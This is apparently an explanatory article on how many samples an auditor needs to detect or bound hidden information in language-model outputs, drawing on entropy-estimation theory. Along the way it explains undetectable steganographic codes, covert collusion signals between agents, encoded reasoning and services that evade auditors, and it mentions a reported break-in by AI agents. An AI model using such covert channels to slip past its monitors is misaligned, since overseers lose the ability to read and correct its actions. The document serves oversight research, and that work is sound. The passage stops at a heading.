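# How many samples an auditor needs to certify hidden information in model outputs

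## What an auditor measures and what a certificate claims

A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a random number generator picks one according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce many different replies, so statisticians treat the model as a source of random text. An auditor is anyone who examines that text for hidden information without knowing the secret code, if there is one. The auditor works from samples, each of which is one output drawn from the model, normally a whole reply of any length.

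Randomness makes it possible to hide information in a model's outputs, because when several replies would serve equally well, whoever controls the choice among them can use it to encode information. This has become a more pressing concern as developers rely on monitors, often other language models, to read what AI agents write and do. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected.

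### What may be hidden

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in text so that an observer does not notice the message. In the standard example, the prisoners' problem, two prisoners plan an escape by letter while a warden reads every letter and will separate them at the first sign of a secret. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) treats the warden's task as a statistical test between two hypotheses, that a letter is innocent or that it hides a message. With a language model, the sender is the model or whoever controls its sampling, the receiver is an outsider who knows the code, and the auditor is the warden. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) describes a method that hides a message in a cover text no longer than the message.

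Agents may also use hidden signals to coordinate. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) defines covert collusion as a group of agents steering towards an outcome that hurts the wider system, such as a rigged procurement auction, while each agent looks legitimate on its own. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, built a small example in a simulated market. A seller's partner was to hold its asking price if the seller's message began with S and lower the price if the message began with L, while everyone else read the message as an ordinary remark about the market.

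Encoded reasoning is harder to classify. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this may help the model in a way readers cannot follow. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, treat this as a model sending a message to itself. In one of their experiments, a model that had to keep track of coin flips learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, reserve "encoded reasoning" for reasoning that is illegible and not disguised as something innocent, and use "steganographic reasoning" for reasoning that appears to be about another topic. They write that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model, though models readily learn to conceal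 a message they are given. Anwar and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably. This broad sense of "encoded reasoning" is convenient for counting samples because the statistical problem is the same in both cases.

In every case, the auditor wants to know whether the output depends on a secret, and how strongly. The secret may be a message, an agreed move or an intermediate result.

### Three claims and what each one needs

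The weakest claim is that the outputs carry some unspecified amount of hidden information. To support it, an auditor usually compares the outputs with a reference distribution, which is the distribution they would have if they carried nothing hidden. Sometimes one sample is enough. Cachin describes a toy scheme in which every innocent message is a string of bits with an even number of ones and every message with a secret in it has an odd number, so a single odd string reveals the scheme. But a sender can also choose a code that leaves the distribution exactly as it was (perfectly secure steganography), and then no number of samples helps an auditor who has only that comparison. The auditor may also be unable to obtain a reference distribution. Anwar and colleagues point out that the search for one is circular for reasoning text, since an auditor who wants to collect benign examples must already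 know which examples are benign.

A stronger claim is that the outputs carry at least B hidden bits. Certifying it requires evidence linking the outputs to the secret, because text can differ greatly from the reference distribution and still carry little information about any secret. The auditor therefore has to observe the secret, control it or find a good proxy for it. Even then, samples alone can certify only small values of B.

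The claim that the outputs carry at most B hidden bits is the one that rules out a hidden message, or at least one long enough to matter. If a batch of replies can carry at most 100 hidden bits, nobody can have sent a 128-bit encryption key in it. This upper bound must hold for every code someone might have used, including codes the auditor never thought of. A detection test that finds nothing does not establish the bound, because the test may be unable to detect the code that was used.

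A certificate states any of these claims about the outputs in a form that someone else can rely on, specifying the probability with which it holds and the assumptions it requires. One might read: "With 95% confidence, replies to this prompt carry at most 4.2 bits each, provided that the samples are independent and that the service treats the auditor like any other customer." The 95% describes the procedure, meaning that if many auditors followed it, at most one in twenty would issue a false certificate. The assumptions matter as much as the percentage, since a service that recognises its auditor can pass the audit and still signal to everyone else.

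The sample complexity of a task is the number of samples needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. Estimating how often a coin lands heads, to within 5 percentage points with 95% probability, takes about 385 flips. Halving the permitted error quadruples that number.

### The quantities, with two coins

Two coins are enough to fix the vocabulary. One is fair, and the other lands heads 90% of the time.

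Entropy is the average unpredictability of an outcome, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). It is 1 bit for the fair coin and 0.47 bits for the biased one. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) Support size is the number of different outcomes with non-zero probability. It is 2 for both coins, because it doesn't depend on how lopsided the odds are. In language models the gap between the two quantities is enormous. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and replies of 250 tokens. That allows about 10^1277 different replies to a single prompt, although the paper adds that a model typically puts serious probability on only a few tokens at each position.

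Mutual information is the number of bits an observer learns about one variable from another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), the entropy of X minus the entropy that remains once Y is known. Suppose a secret is a fair coin flip and the first word of a reply matches it 90% of the time. An observer who knows the code has 1 bit of uncertainty about the secret before reading the word and 0.47 bits afterwards, so the observer learns 0.53 bits from the word.

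Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, and ranges from 0 to 1. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|, which is 0.4 for the two coins. KL divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio under P, D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)). It depends on the order of the distributions, and is 0.74 bits from the fair coin to the biased one and 0.53 bits the other way. It is infinite whenever P allows an outcome that Q never produces, as in Cachin's scheme with odd and even strings. Denamganaï chose total variation for this reason. With only a few samples of each version of a message, some action often appears under one version and never under the other, which makes the estimated KL divergence infinite whatever the true value.

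A test's false positive rate is the probability that it raises an alarm when there is nothing to find, and its power is the probability that it raises one when there is something to find. Suppose an auditor wants to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 90% of the time. If the auditor flips the coin ten times and calls it biased on nine or more heads, the false positive rate is 1.1% and the power is 74%. Lowering the threshold to eight heads raises the power to 93%, but it also raises the false positive rate to 5.5%. Gao and colleagues follow a common convention and fix the false positive rate at 5%, then look for the test with the most power. With a single flip, the power can exceed the false positive rate by at most 0.4, which is the total variation distance between the two coins.

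### Levels of access

How samples were obtained affects what an auditor can do with them. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating an incident afterwards, which tend to involve different kinds of access. The usual labels don't reliably describe that access because papers define them differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an investigator with grey-box access has logs, prompts and records of tool use, but not the model. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), grey-box access means a limited view of the model's internals, including token probabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) avoids the problem by listing concrete types of access, such as sampling interfaces and system logs. Five levels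 of access matter for counting samples.

| Level | What the auditor has | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Logged text | Past outputs, perhaps with their prompts | Statistics on a fixed set of samples, under conditions the auditor did not choose |
| Fresh samples | The ability to send prompts and collect replies | Repeated draws from the same prompt, up to the budget |
| Samples from a chosen prefix | The ability to fix or edit the preceding text and sample what follows | Tests of whether a particular passage changes what comes next |
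| Next-token probabilities (logit access) | The model's probability for each candidate token | The exact probability of any given reply, without counting repeats |
| Recorded random seeds | The starting values of the random number generator, and a way to rerun the model | A check that a logged reply is the one that honest sampling would have produced |

Auditors do not always get the access described in the second row. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the three outside researchers who investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could not query the main model involved. Denamganaï's test requires the access in the third row, because the overseer replays an agent's logged prompt with one message reworded and checks whether the agent acts differently.

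Goyal and colleagues also measured how far extra data can replace access to a model's internals. They trained small neural networks to tell lies from honest replies in four open-weight language models, and scored them by the chance that a lie ranks above an honest reply, where 0.5 is guesswork. On average, networks given 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers scored 0.90, and networks given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92. In another task, the auditor had to spot a developer who answered a query with a classifier's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the classifier's yes-or-no output scored about 0.50, however many queries it made. Neither task is a search for hidden messages, so the amounts of data needed to replace access do not carry over. However, steganography has an exact counterpart to the second result, where more queries do not improve the score,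 and a very small example can show it.

### Sixteen greetings

Suppose a model opens every reply with one of 16 greetings, each with probability 1/16. The support size is 16 and the entropy is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. A sender and a receiver secretly agree to split the greetings into two groups of eight. The sender picks at random from one group to signal a 0 and from the other to signal a 1. The bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

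Each greeting still appears with probability ½ × ⅛ = 1/16, so the total variation distance and the KL divergence from the honest distribution are both 0. Any test on the greetings alone has power equal to its false positive rate, however many replies the auditor collects. Suspecting a split does not help, because the observed frequencies fit equally well all 6,435 ways to divide 16 greetings into two groups of eight. Yet the receiver reads the bit without error. The greeting has 4 bits of entropy, and 3 remain once the bit is known, so the mutual information between the bit and the greeting is 1 bit.

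Cachin's construction divides the possible cover texts into two halves of equal probability. It works only if the transmitted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the bits of real messages seldom are. If 90% of the bits were 0, greetings from one half would open 90% of the replies, and the distribution would differ from the honest one by 0.4 in total variation, the same distance as between the two coins. The greeting would then be much easier to catch and would carry only 0.47 bits instead of 1. To avoid this, the sender and receiver share a random bit as a key, which determines whether they flip the message bit. The transmitted bit is then equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the message.

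With better access, an auditor can detect the channel from a few samples. Suppose the secret bit is in the prompt and the auditor can hold it fixed while drawing fresh replies. Only eight greetings will then appear. The probability that 20 honest replies would all stay within some set of eight greetings is at most 1.2%, so 20 samples expose a channel that no number of samples could reveal without this access. If the auditor can see next-token probabilities, one query is enough, because eight greetings have a probability of ⅛ and the others 0. If the sender steers the random draw instead of changing the model, those probabilities stay at 1/16 and reveal nothing, but the auditor can detect the channel from recorded seeds, provided that the sender could not choose them. The honest draw lands in the wrong group half the time, and the sender has to override it, so the chance that ten replies all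 match their seeds is 1 in 1,024.

An auditor with none of this can still measure the 4 bits of entropy, which sets an upper limit on the hidden information. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the output, so no code can carry more than 4 bits in one greeting. A sender can reach that limit by giving each of the 16 greetings its own meaning and sending 4 uniform bits at a time, again with no visible change. Cachin proved a general version for long series of independent cover texts, in which the hidden message can approach the total entropy of the series while the KL divergence per text stays below any level the sender chooses. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to messages between agents. It gives a covert capacity proportional to the number of tokens times the entropy per token, and puts the entropy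 per token at several bits for typical traffic. That figure can be far too high for a particular system, since a five-token greeting from the list of 16 averages 0.8 bits per token.

The entropy is 4 bits whether the model hides nothing, signals one bit by secretly dividing the greetings into two groups, or uses all 16 greetings as a code. Entropy limits how much a reply can hide, but it isn't evidence that the reply hides anything.

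## Theory of estimating entropy and support size from samples

An auditor who uses entropy as an upper limit on hidden information has to estimate it from samples. The obvious method is the plug-in estimator, which puts the observed frequencies into the entropy formula as if they were the true probabilities. It tends to underestimate entropy, so the outputs could hide more information than the estimated limit.

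Suppose a model has 2^20 (about a million) equally likely replies to a prompt, so its entropy is 20 bits, and an auditor samples 1,000 replies. If all 1,000 differ, each has an observed frequency of 1/1,000, and the formula gives log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits. This is the highest estimate the formula can give from 1,000 samples. The auditor would conclude that a reply can hide at most about 10 bits, when it can hide 20.

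### Bias and the Miller–Madow correction

The same thing happens on a small scale with a fair coin, whose true entropy is 1 bit. If you flip it twice, the plug-in estimate is 0 bits when both flips match and 1 bit when they differ. Each happens half the time, so the estimate averages 0.5 bits. The observed frequencies are correct on average, but the curve −p log p bends downwards, so random errors in p lower the result more than they raise it. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) proves that the plug-in estimate is too low on average for any distribution over a finite set, and that the average shortfall equals the average KL divergence from the observed frequencies to the true probabilities.

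When the number of samples n is much larger than the number of possible outputs k, the shortfall is close to (k − 1)/(2n) nats. The Miller–Madow correction adds this amount back, usually using the number of different outputs in the sample in place of k. It works well on small problems. With 100 samples of the sixteen greetings from the earlier example, the shortfall is about 0.11 bits, and the correction removes nearly all of it.

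The correction does little for the model with a million replies, adding 999/2,000 of a nat, or 0.72 bits, which brings the estimate to 10.7 bits. It can never add more than half a nat, because a sample of n replies contains at most n different ones. Using the true k instead of the observed count would be worse, because the formula would add 524 nats. The formula is an approximation for the case where every output has appeared many times, so it doesn't apply here, where almost none of the possible replies has appeared.

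Repeating the measurement does not reveal the error. A batch of 1,000 replies from this model contains 0.48 repeated pairs on average, and each pair lowers the plug-in estimate by 0.002 bits. Estimates from different batches would therefore agree to within a few thousandths of a bit, but all would be wrong by 10 bits. Paninski (2003), writing for neuroscientists in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, found that when samples are scarce, estimates are likely to be biased even after a "bias correction", and standard confidence intervals drastically understate the error.

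### How the error depends on the number of samples

*Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (Wu and Yang, 2016) and *Minimax Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (Jiao, Venkat and colleagues, 2014) independently derive the smallest error that any estimator can guarantee. Both use an estimator's mean squared error on the distribution over k outputs where that error is largest. The rates below omit constant factors, use natural logarithms and apply once n exceeds the threshold in the last column.

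| Estimator | Worst-case mean squared error | Samples needed for a small error |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | (k/n)² + (log k)²/n | More than about k |
| Best possible | (k/(n log k))² + (log k)²/n | More than about k/log k |

In each row, the term containing k/n is the squared bias, and the other term is the variance between batches of samples. The variance is rarely the obstacle, because it depends on k only through log k. A large k requires many samples because of the bias, which is the only part that a better estimator reduces. To get within ε nats, the best estimator needs about k/(ε log k) or (log k)²/ε² samples, whichever is larger.

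As Jiao and colleagues summarise it, the best estimator with n samples performs about as well as the plug-in estimator with n ln n. An auditor with 100,000 samples therefore gets roughly the accuracy that the plug-in would give with 1.15 million. Older methods lack this advantage and still need about k samples in the worst case. These include Miller–Madow, the jackknife (which recomputes the estimate with each sample left out in turn and extrapolates from the differences), and Bayesian smoothing with a Dirichlet prior (which in effect adds a small constant to every count).

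The plug-in estimator is adequate when data are plentiful. Wu and Yang show that it matches the best rate once n exceeds about k²/(log k)², which is about 33 samples for sixteen greetings.

Learning the whole distribution takes about k samples, so it was not obvious that entropy could be estimated with fewer. Wu and Yang quote the mathematician Dobrushin, who argued in 1958 that estimating a single number ought not to require finding all k probabilities first. Paninski (2004), in *Estimating Entropy on m Bins Given Fewer Than m Samples*, proved that an estimator using fewer than k samples exists but did not construct one. Gregory and Paul Valiant constructed one in 2011 and proved that the number of samples required grows in proportion to k/log k.

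### How the best estimators work

Entropy is a sum with one term, p log(1/p), for each possible output. The expected value of any estimator based on n samples is a polynomial in the unknown probabilities, and p log(1/p) is not a polynomial, so no estimator can be free of bias. Powers of p, on the other hand, are easy to estimate without bias. The fraction of pairs of samples in which both members are a given output is an unbiased estimate of p², the fraction of triples does the same for p³, and so on. Wu and Yang therefore replace the awkward function with a polynomial wherever the plug-in does badly. Their method has five steps:

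1. Split the samples at random into two halves and count how often each output appears in each half.
2. Use one half to sort the outputs. An output is rare if its count is below a threshold proportional to log k, and common otherwise.
3. For each rare output, take the polynomial of degree about log k that stays closest to p log(1/p) for probabilities between 0 and about (log k)/n. Estimate each power of p from the other half of the samples.
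4. For each common output, use the plug-in term and add 1/(2n), which is the Miller–Madow correction for a single output.
5. Add up the terms. If the total is below 0 or above log k, move it to the nearer limit.

A higher-degree polynomial reduces bias by following the curve more closely, but it increases variance because it relies on many samples coinciding, which seldom happens. In Wu and Yang's tests with k = 100,000, the polynomial had degree 18 and an output counted as rare if it appeared at most 18 times. They used all the samples for both sorting and estimation, since the split in the first step is there to make the proof tractable. With between 1,000 and 5,000 samples, the method did much better than Miller–Madow on all four types of distribution they tried.

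In Wu and Yang's version, the polynomial is slightly above zero at p = 0, so outputs that never appeared also contribute to the estimate, and the user has to know k. Jiao and colleagues drop that constant. Their estimator achieves the same rate without k, which helps an auditor who may not know how many replies are possible.

### Why no estimator can do better

The proof of the lower bound uses two families of distributions that have different entropies but produce almost the same data. Each distribution in a family gives each of k outputs the probability U/k, where U is a random number with mean 1 drawn separately for each output.

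As a crude example, if U is always 1, the distribution is uniform over all k outputs. If U is 0 or 2 with equal chance, the distribution is uniform over a random half of them, and its entropy is about 1 bit lower. An auditor who doesn't know which half is in use can only tell the two cases apart by counting repeated outputs. The expected number of repeated pairs depends on the average of U², which is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. With k = 2^20 and 1,000 samples, the auditor would expect 0.48 repeated pairs in the first case and 0.95 in the second. A single batch of that size can hardly separate the two, but a few thousand samples can.

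The two versions of U must have the same average of U² to fool an auditor who counts pairs, and also the same average of U³ to fool one who counts triples as well. Wu and Yang match about log k of these averages, known as moments, while making the average of U log(1/U) differ as much as possible. With about k/log k samples or fewer, the counts depend so little on the higher moments that no statistical test can reliably distinguish the two families. Their entropies still differ by a fixed amount, so any estimator must be wrong about at least one of them.

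The largest entropy gap that can survive this matching depends on how badly a polynomial of the same degree approximates the logarithm. The estimator's bias comes from the same kind of approximation error, which is why the best method and the lower bound have the same rate. Neither a cleverer method nor more computing power can improve on that rate.

### Estimating what the sample missed

Valiant and Valiant (2017) reach the k/log k rate by a different method in *Estimating the Unseen*. Entropy does not depend on which output has which probability, so they discard the labels and keep only the sample's "fingerprint", a list of how many outputs appeared once, how many appeared twice, and so on. In one of their examples, a sample of ten animals contains five mice, three birds, a cat and a dog. Its fingerprint is (2, 0, 1, 0, 1), because two species appeared once, one appeared three times and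 one appeared five times.

The method then infers a distribution from the observed fingerprint. Each candidate distribution is described only by how many outputs have each probability, which is enough to calculate the average fingerprint it would produce. The method uses a linear program (a standard way of optimising under linear constraints) to find candidates whose average fingerprint is close to the observed one. According to a review published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the practical version adds a second linear program to select the "simplest plausible" candidate. The auditor then computes the entropy of that distribution.

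Most other estimators, including those built from polynomials, are essentially weighted sums of the numbers in the fingerprint. Valiant and Valiant showed in *The Power of Linear Estimators* that such sums can also be optimal up to a constant factor, but they report that reconstruction seems to work better in practice when there are fewer samples than outputs. In Wu and Yang's experiments, the two approaches were about equally accurate in that range, but reconstruction was much slower to compute.

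Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on an older and simpler use of the fingerprint during the Second World War, as part of the effort against the Enigma cipher. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of everything that has not appeared yet, is the fraction of samples that appeared exactly once. In Valiant and Valiant's island example, the estimate is 2/10. The true missing mass is 1/8, the combined probability of bears and wolves, which the sample missed.

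The Good–Turing estimate implies that if nearly every reply in a sample is unique, nearly all the probability lies on replies that have not appeared (the missing mass). The plug-in entropy estimate is then close to log₂ n, which reflects the sample size n more than the model. The missing mass does not determine the entropy, which also depends on how many replies share that mass.

Some estimators, such as Chao–Shen, fill this gap with a guess. Chao–Shen scales the observed frequencies down to leave room for the missing mass, then gives more weight to outputs that the sample was likely to miss. From 1,000 different replies it gives 19.9 bits, where the jackknife gives 11.4. The true value in the example is 20 bits, but the close match is a coincidence, because the formula always gives about 2 log₂ n when every sample is unique. It would also have given 19.9 bits for a model with 40 or 400 bits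 of entropy.

### Support size

Support size is harder to estimate than entropy because every possible output adds one to the support size, however improbable it is. A distribution can contain any number of outputs too rare to appear in the sample, so without further assumptions no estimator can have a bounded error. The usual assumption is that every possible output has probability at least 1/k, which implies that there are at most k of them.

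Under that assumption, Wu and Yang (2015) found in *Chebyshev polynomials, moment matching, and optimal estimation of the unseen* that estimating the support size to within εk, with 90% probability, takes about (k/log k) · log²(1/ε) samples. Counting the different outputs in the sample takes about k log(1/ε). For k = 1,000,000 and an error of 5% of k, with constants omitted, their method needs about 650,000 samples and counting needs about 3 million.

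The assumption fits a language model badly. A model normally gives every token in its vocabulary a nonzero probability, so every possible string is in the support unless the service removes unlikely tokens before sampling. Even if it does, a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the least likely reply can still be extremely improbable, and k has to be enormous. Entropy is the better target because very rare outputs add little to it unless there are a great many of them.

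### The rates applied to a language model

For the 128,256-token vocabulary, if nothing is known about the model's probabilities, the table gives the sample sizes at which the error begins to fall below about one nat. It again omits constants.

| Length of reply | Possible replies (k) | Plug-in (about k) | Best estimator (about k/ln k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 128,256 | 128,000 | 10,900 |
| 2 tokens | 1.6 × 10^10 | 16 billion | 700 million |
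| 50 tokens | 2.5 × 10^255 | 2.5 × 10^255 | 4.3 × 10^252 |

For a single token, the best estimator reduces a large audit to a modest one. A million samples are enough to audit one token with either method, but two tokens require more than that even with the best estimator. At 50 tokens, the best estimator needs 588 times fewer samples than the plug-in, but still far more than anyone could collect.

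These figures are for the worst case. A language model is not a worst case, because it usually puts most of the probability on a few tokens at each position. An auditor who could rely on such a regularity might need far fewer samples.

### What structure saves

Knowing that all possible outputs are equally likely reduces the required sample size the most. The auditor then only needs to estimate the number of possible outputs, k, which can be done by counting repeats, as in the birthday problem. Jiao and colleagues note that somewhat more than √k samples are enough. For the model with 2^20 equally likely replies, √k is 1,024. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 48 repeated pairs, enough to estimate the entropy to within about 0.2 bits. The plug-in estimate from the same sample could not exceed 13.3 bits, although the true entropy is 20 bits.

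Real replies are not equally likely, so counting pairs gives the wrong entropy. Suppose a model gives one stock reply 10% of the time and otherwise picks uniformly from 2^20 others. Its entropy is 18.5 bits, but almost all the repeats in a sample will be copies of the stock reply, so an auditor who assumed uniformity would infer about 100 possible replies and an entropy of 6.6 bits. This error again makes the limit too low. Even if all replies were equally likely, counting pairs would require about 5 × 10^127 samples for 50-token replies.

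A weaker assumption is that probabilities fall off quickly when the outputs are ranked from most to least likely. *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (Mesner, 2025) considers distributions in which the probability of the output at rank j falls at least as fast as 1/j². The error guarantee then doesn't depend on the number of possible outputs, which may be infinite. With n samples, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so four times the samples halve the error. The plug-in estimator achieves the same rate. The guarantee is weaker when probabilities fall more slowly. If they fall as 1/j^1.25, halving the guaranteed error takes 32 times the samples. Word frequencies in natural language fall roughly as 1/j, which is too slow for Mesner's theorem to apply.

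A rate of 1/n also applies only once the sample is large enough. The model with a million equally likely replies satisfies Mesner's condition, since no reply beyond the millionth has any probability, but his estimator still gives only 10.8 bits from 1,000 different replies. The auditor would need to know that the fast decay begins within the part of the ranking that the sample covers.

The auditor may instead know that the entropy is low. *Adaptive Estimation of Shannon Entropy* (Han, Jiao and Weissman, 2015) addresses the complaint that worst-case rates are too pessimistic by studying distributions with entropy of at most H nats. If H is close to its maximum, log k, the assumption does not reduce the number of samples needed. If H is much smaller, the best estimator needs about k^(1−ε/H)/H samples to get within ε, and it does not require H as an input. Suppose 50-token replies have at most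 50 nats of entropy, or about 1.4 bits per token, and the auditor will accept an error of 5 nats. The requirement falls from about 10^252 samples to about 10^228. The assumption is also somewhat circular, because an auditor who knows that the entropy is at most H already has an upper limit on hidden information before drawing any samples.

Without a limit on the length of replies, the set of possible outputs is infinite. Paninski recounts a theorem by Antos and Kontoyiannis that no entropy estimator has a guaranteed rate of convergence in this setting. For any given rate, there is a distribution with finite entropy on which the error shrinks more slowly. *Dimension-Free Empirical Entropy Estimation* (Cohen, Koolyk and colleagues, 2022) shows that knowing an upper bound on the entropy does not help, because the worst-case error stays at a fixed fraction of that bound however many samples one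 takes. This is because a tiny probability spread over a vast number of outputs can contribute any amount of entropy. For example, a model that gives the same reply 99.99% of the time, and otherwise picks one of 2^100,000 long replies at random, has 10 bits of entropy, but there is a 90% chance that 1,000 samples from it will all be identical.

Cohen and colleagues find that a slightly stronger assumption is enough. Entropy is the average of log 1/p. If the auditor can bound the average of (log 1/p)², the plug-in estimator's error shrinks as the sample grows, and the auditor can bound that error from the sample itself. But the guaranteed error falls only as 1/log n, where n is the number of samples, so to halve it the auditor has to square n, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

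### Tests on natural language

Researchers have tested these estimators on human text, mostly by counting single words. Arora and colleagues took word frequencies from English, German, Dutch, Mongolian and Tagalog, treated them as the true distribution, and drew samples of 100 to 100,000 words. They compared the plug-in with six alternatives. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which gives extra weight to words that the sample could easily have missed, was best below about 2,000 words, but with more data it overestimated the entropy and eventually did worse than the plug-in. The other five alternatives beat the plug-in at every sample size. With 10,000 words or more, the best estimators were Chao–Shen and a Bayesian method by Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek (NSB), which starts by assuming that all entropy values are about equally plausible.

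Wu and Yang tested their support-size estimator on the *New York Times* from 1987 to 2007, which contains about a billion words, 2,047,985 of them distinct. From a sample of 20% of the paragraphs, their estimate of the number of distinct words was off by about 10%. They attribute this error to the sampling, because the theory assumes independent samples and words from the same paragraph are not independent. Their estimator took less than 15 minutes on all 20 years, whereas the linear-programming method took over 100 hours on a single year.

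They also estimated how many words Shakespeare knew. His works contain 31,534 different words, and their estimate ranged from 63,148 to 73,460, depending on whether they set the smallest possible probability at 1/600,000 or 1/1,000,000. A statistical estimate from 1976 was 66,534. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody can check either estimate, and theirs changes by 16% depending on an assumption that can't be verified from the data.

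For an auditor who has access to the secret, mutual information is the more relevant quantity, and the plug-in overestimates it even though it underestimates entropy. Mutual information is the total entropy minus the entropy that remains once the secret is known. To estimate the remaining entropy, the auditor has to divide the samples among the possible secrets, so each estimate uses fewer samples and is even further below the true value, which makes the difference too large. If an honest model picks one of the sixteen greetings at random and the auditor compares 100 replies with an unrelated coin flip, the plug-in estimate of hidden information is about 0.11 bits on average, although the true value is zero.

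Arora and colleagues found errors of this kind in published linguistics. They repeated a study of how much the adjectives attached to a noun reveal about its grammatical gender, expressing the result as a percentage of the maximum possible. Switching from the plug-in estimator to NSB reduced the figure from 20.0% to 11.4% in Italian, from 30.5% to 17.1% in Polish and from 20.5% to 10.5% in Spanish. Arabic had the fewest samples (2,483) and the highest plug-in figure, 45.3%, which NSB reduced to 34.8%. The effect remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages.

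In *Beyond Maximum Likelihood*, Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2014) show that estimating the mutual information between two variables with k possible values each takes about k² samples with the plug-in estimator and about k²/ln k with the best estimator. In a simulation, they used such estimates to infer which of seven variables, each with 200 possible values, depended directly on which others. The better estimator recovered the pattern perfectly from a little over 5,000 samples, while the plug-in estimator still had the maximum possible error at 25,000.

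An auditor who only wants to know whether there is any dependence can use a crude estimator. In another replication, Arora and colleagues measured how similarly pairs of European languages assign grammatical gender. For Croatian and Slovak, the plug-in estimator gave 0.54 nats and NSB gave 0.46. They then shuffled the data 1,000 times to see what values chance would produce, and the same pairs stood out whichever estimator they used. Shuffling leaves much of the bias in place, so the comparison with chance can be fair even when the estimate is too high. An auditor could shuffle secrets among replies in the same way to learn whether the replies depend on the secret, though not by how many bits.

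## Why samples alone cannot certify large amounts of information

To prove that replies carry a lot of hidden information, an auditor needs a lower bound that holds with a stated probability, because an estimate may be too high. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) shows that no such bound can be large if the auditor has only samples. This result applies to every method, however much computing power it uses.

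McAllester and Stratos prove a limit on any procedure that takes N independent samples of a pair, such as a secret and the reply that may depend on it, and outputs a lower bound on their mutual information. For every possible distribution of secrets and replies, the output must be no higher than the true mutual information with 99% probability. Any procedure that meets this requirement and uses 50 or more samples will output at most 2 ln N + 5 nats in at least 96% of runs, whether the true value is 50 bits or 5,000.

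An auditor with N samples can certify a KL divergence of at most ln N nats. This result applies to D(P‖Q) when the auditor knows P exactly and knows Q only through samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states the same limit for an auditor who has samples from both distributions.

| Samples | Most mutual information they can certify | Most KL divergence they can certify |
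|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27 bits | 10 bits |
| 1 million | 47 bits | 20 bits |
| 1 billion | 67 bits | 30 bits |
| 10^14 | 100 bits | 47 bits |

To certify 100 bits of mutual information, an auditor needs at least 9 × 10^13 samples, which would take nearly 3,000 years to collect at a thousand replies a second. The minimum for 47 bits is a million samples, but often no procedure can certify 47 bits from that many.

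### Why the samples look the same

If a sender draws a secret at random from 2^100 possibilities and has a different reply for each one, the secret and the reply share 100 bits of information. An auditor who collects a million secret-reply pairs will find no repeated secrets or replies. If the sender had instead picked 2^47 of those secrets at random beforehand and used only those, the secret and the reply would share 47 bits. The chance of any repeat among a million draws would still be only 0.4%, so the data would look the same. A procedure that certified 60 bits in the first case would therefore also certify 60 bits in the second, where the claim is false.

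McAllester and Stratos extend this argument to every source. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the reply, so a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. They rank the replies by probability and keep the top kN² as they are, where k is a constant. They then spread the remaining probability evenly over kN² further replies. The altered source has 2kN² possible replies, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²), or 2 ln N + ln 2k. In both sources, each reply outside the top kN² is so improbable that N samples are unlikely to contain any of them twice. The sample's fingerprint (how many replies appeared once, twice and so on) therefore looks the same for both sources, so a valid bound has to be low enough to hold for the altered source too.

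The factor of 2 comes from the birthday problem, since repeats among N replies can reveal the size of a pool of up to roughly N² replies. Counting repeats can certify an amount of entropy fairly close to the ceiling. If a million replies are all different, an auditor can state with 99% confidence that the entropy is at least 34 bits, whatever the source.

Mutual information can be much harder to certify. In the example with 2^100 secrets, an auditor who does not know the code cannot certify any, because a million pairs would contain a million different secrets and a million different replies even if the replies had nothing to do with the secrets.

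The proof for KL divergence hides a rare component in the source:

1. Take the known distribution P and the sampled source Q, however far apart they are.
2. Build an altered source that draws from Q most of the time but from P with probability 1/N.
3. The altered source gives every outcome at least 1/N of the probability that P gives it. The log-likelihood ratio therefore never exceeds ln N, and neither does its average, the KL divergence.
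4. In N draws from the altered source, there is at least a one in four chance that none comes from P. The samples are then exactly what Q would have produced.
5. A valid procedure must almost always report ln N or less on the altered source. It cannot recognise the cases in step 4, so it must usually report ln N or less on Q as well.

### Upper limits are easier to certify

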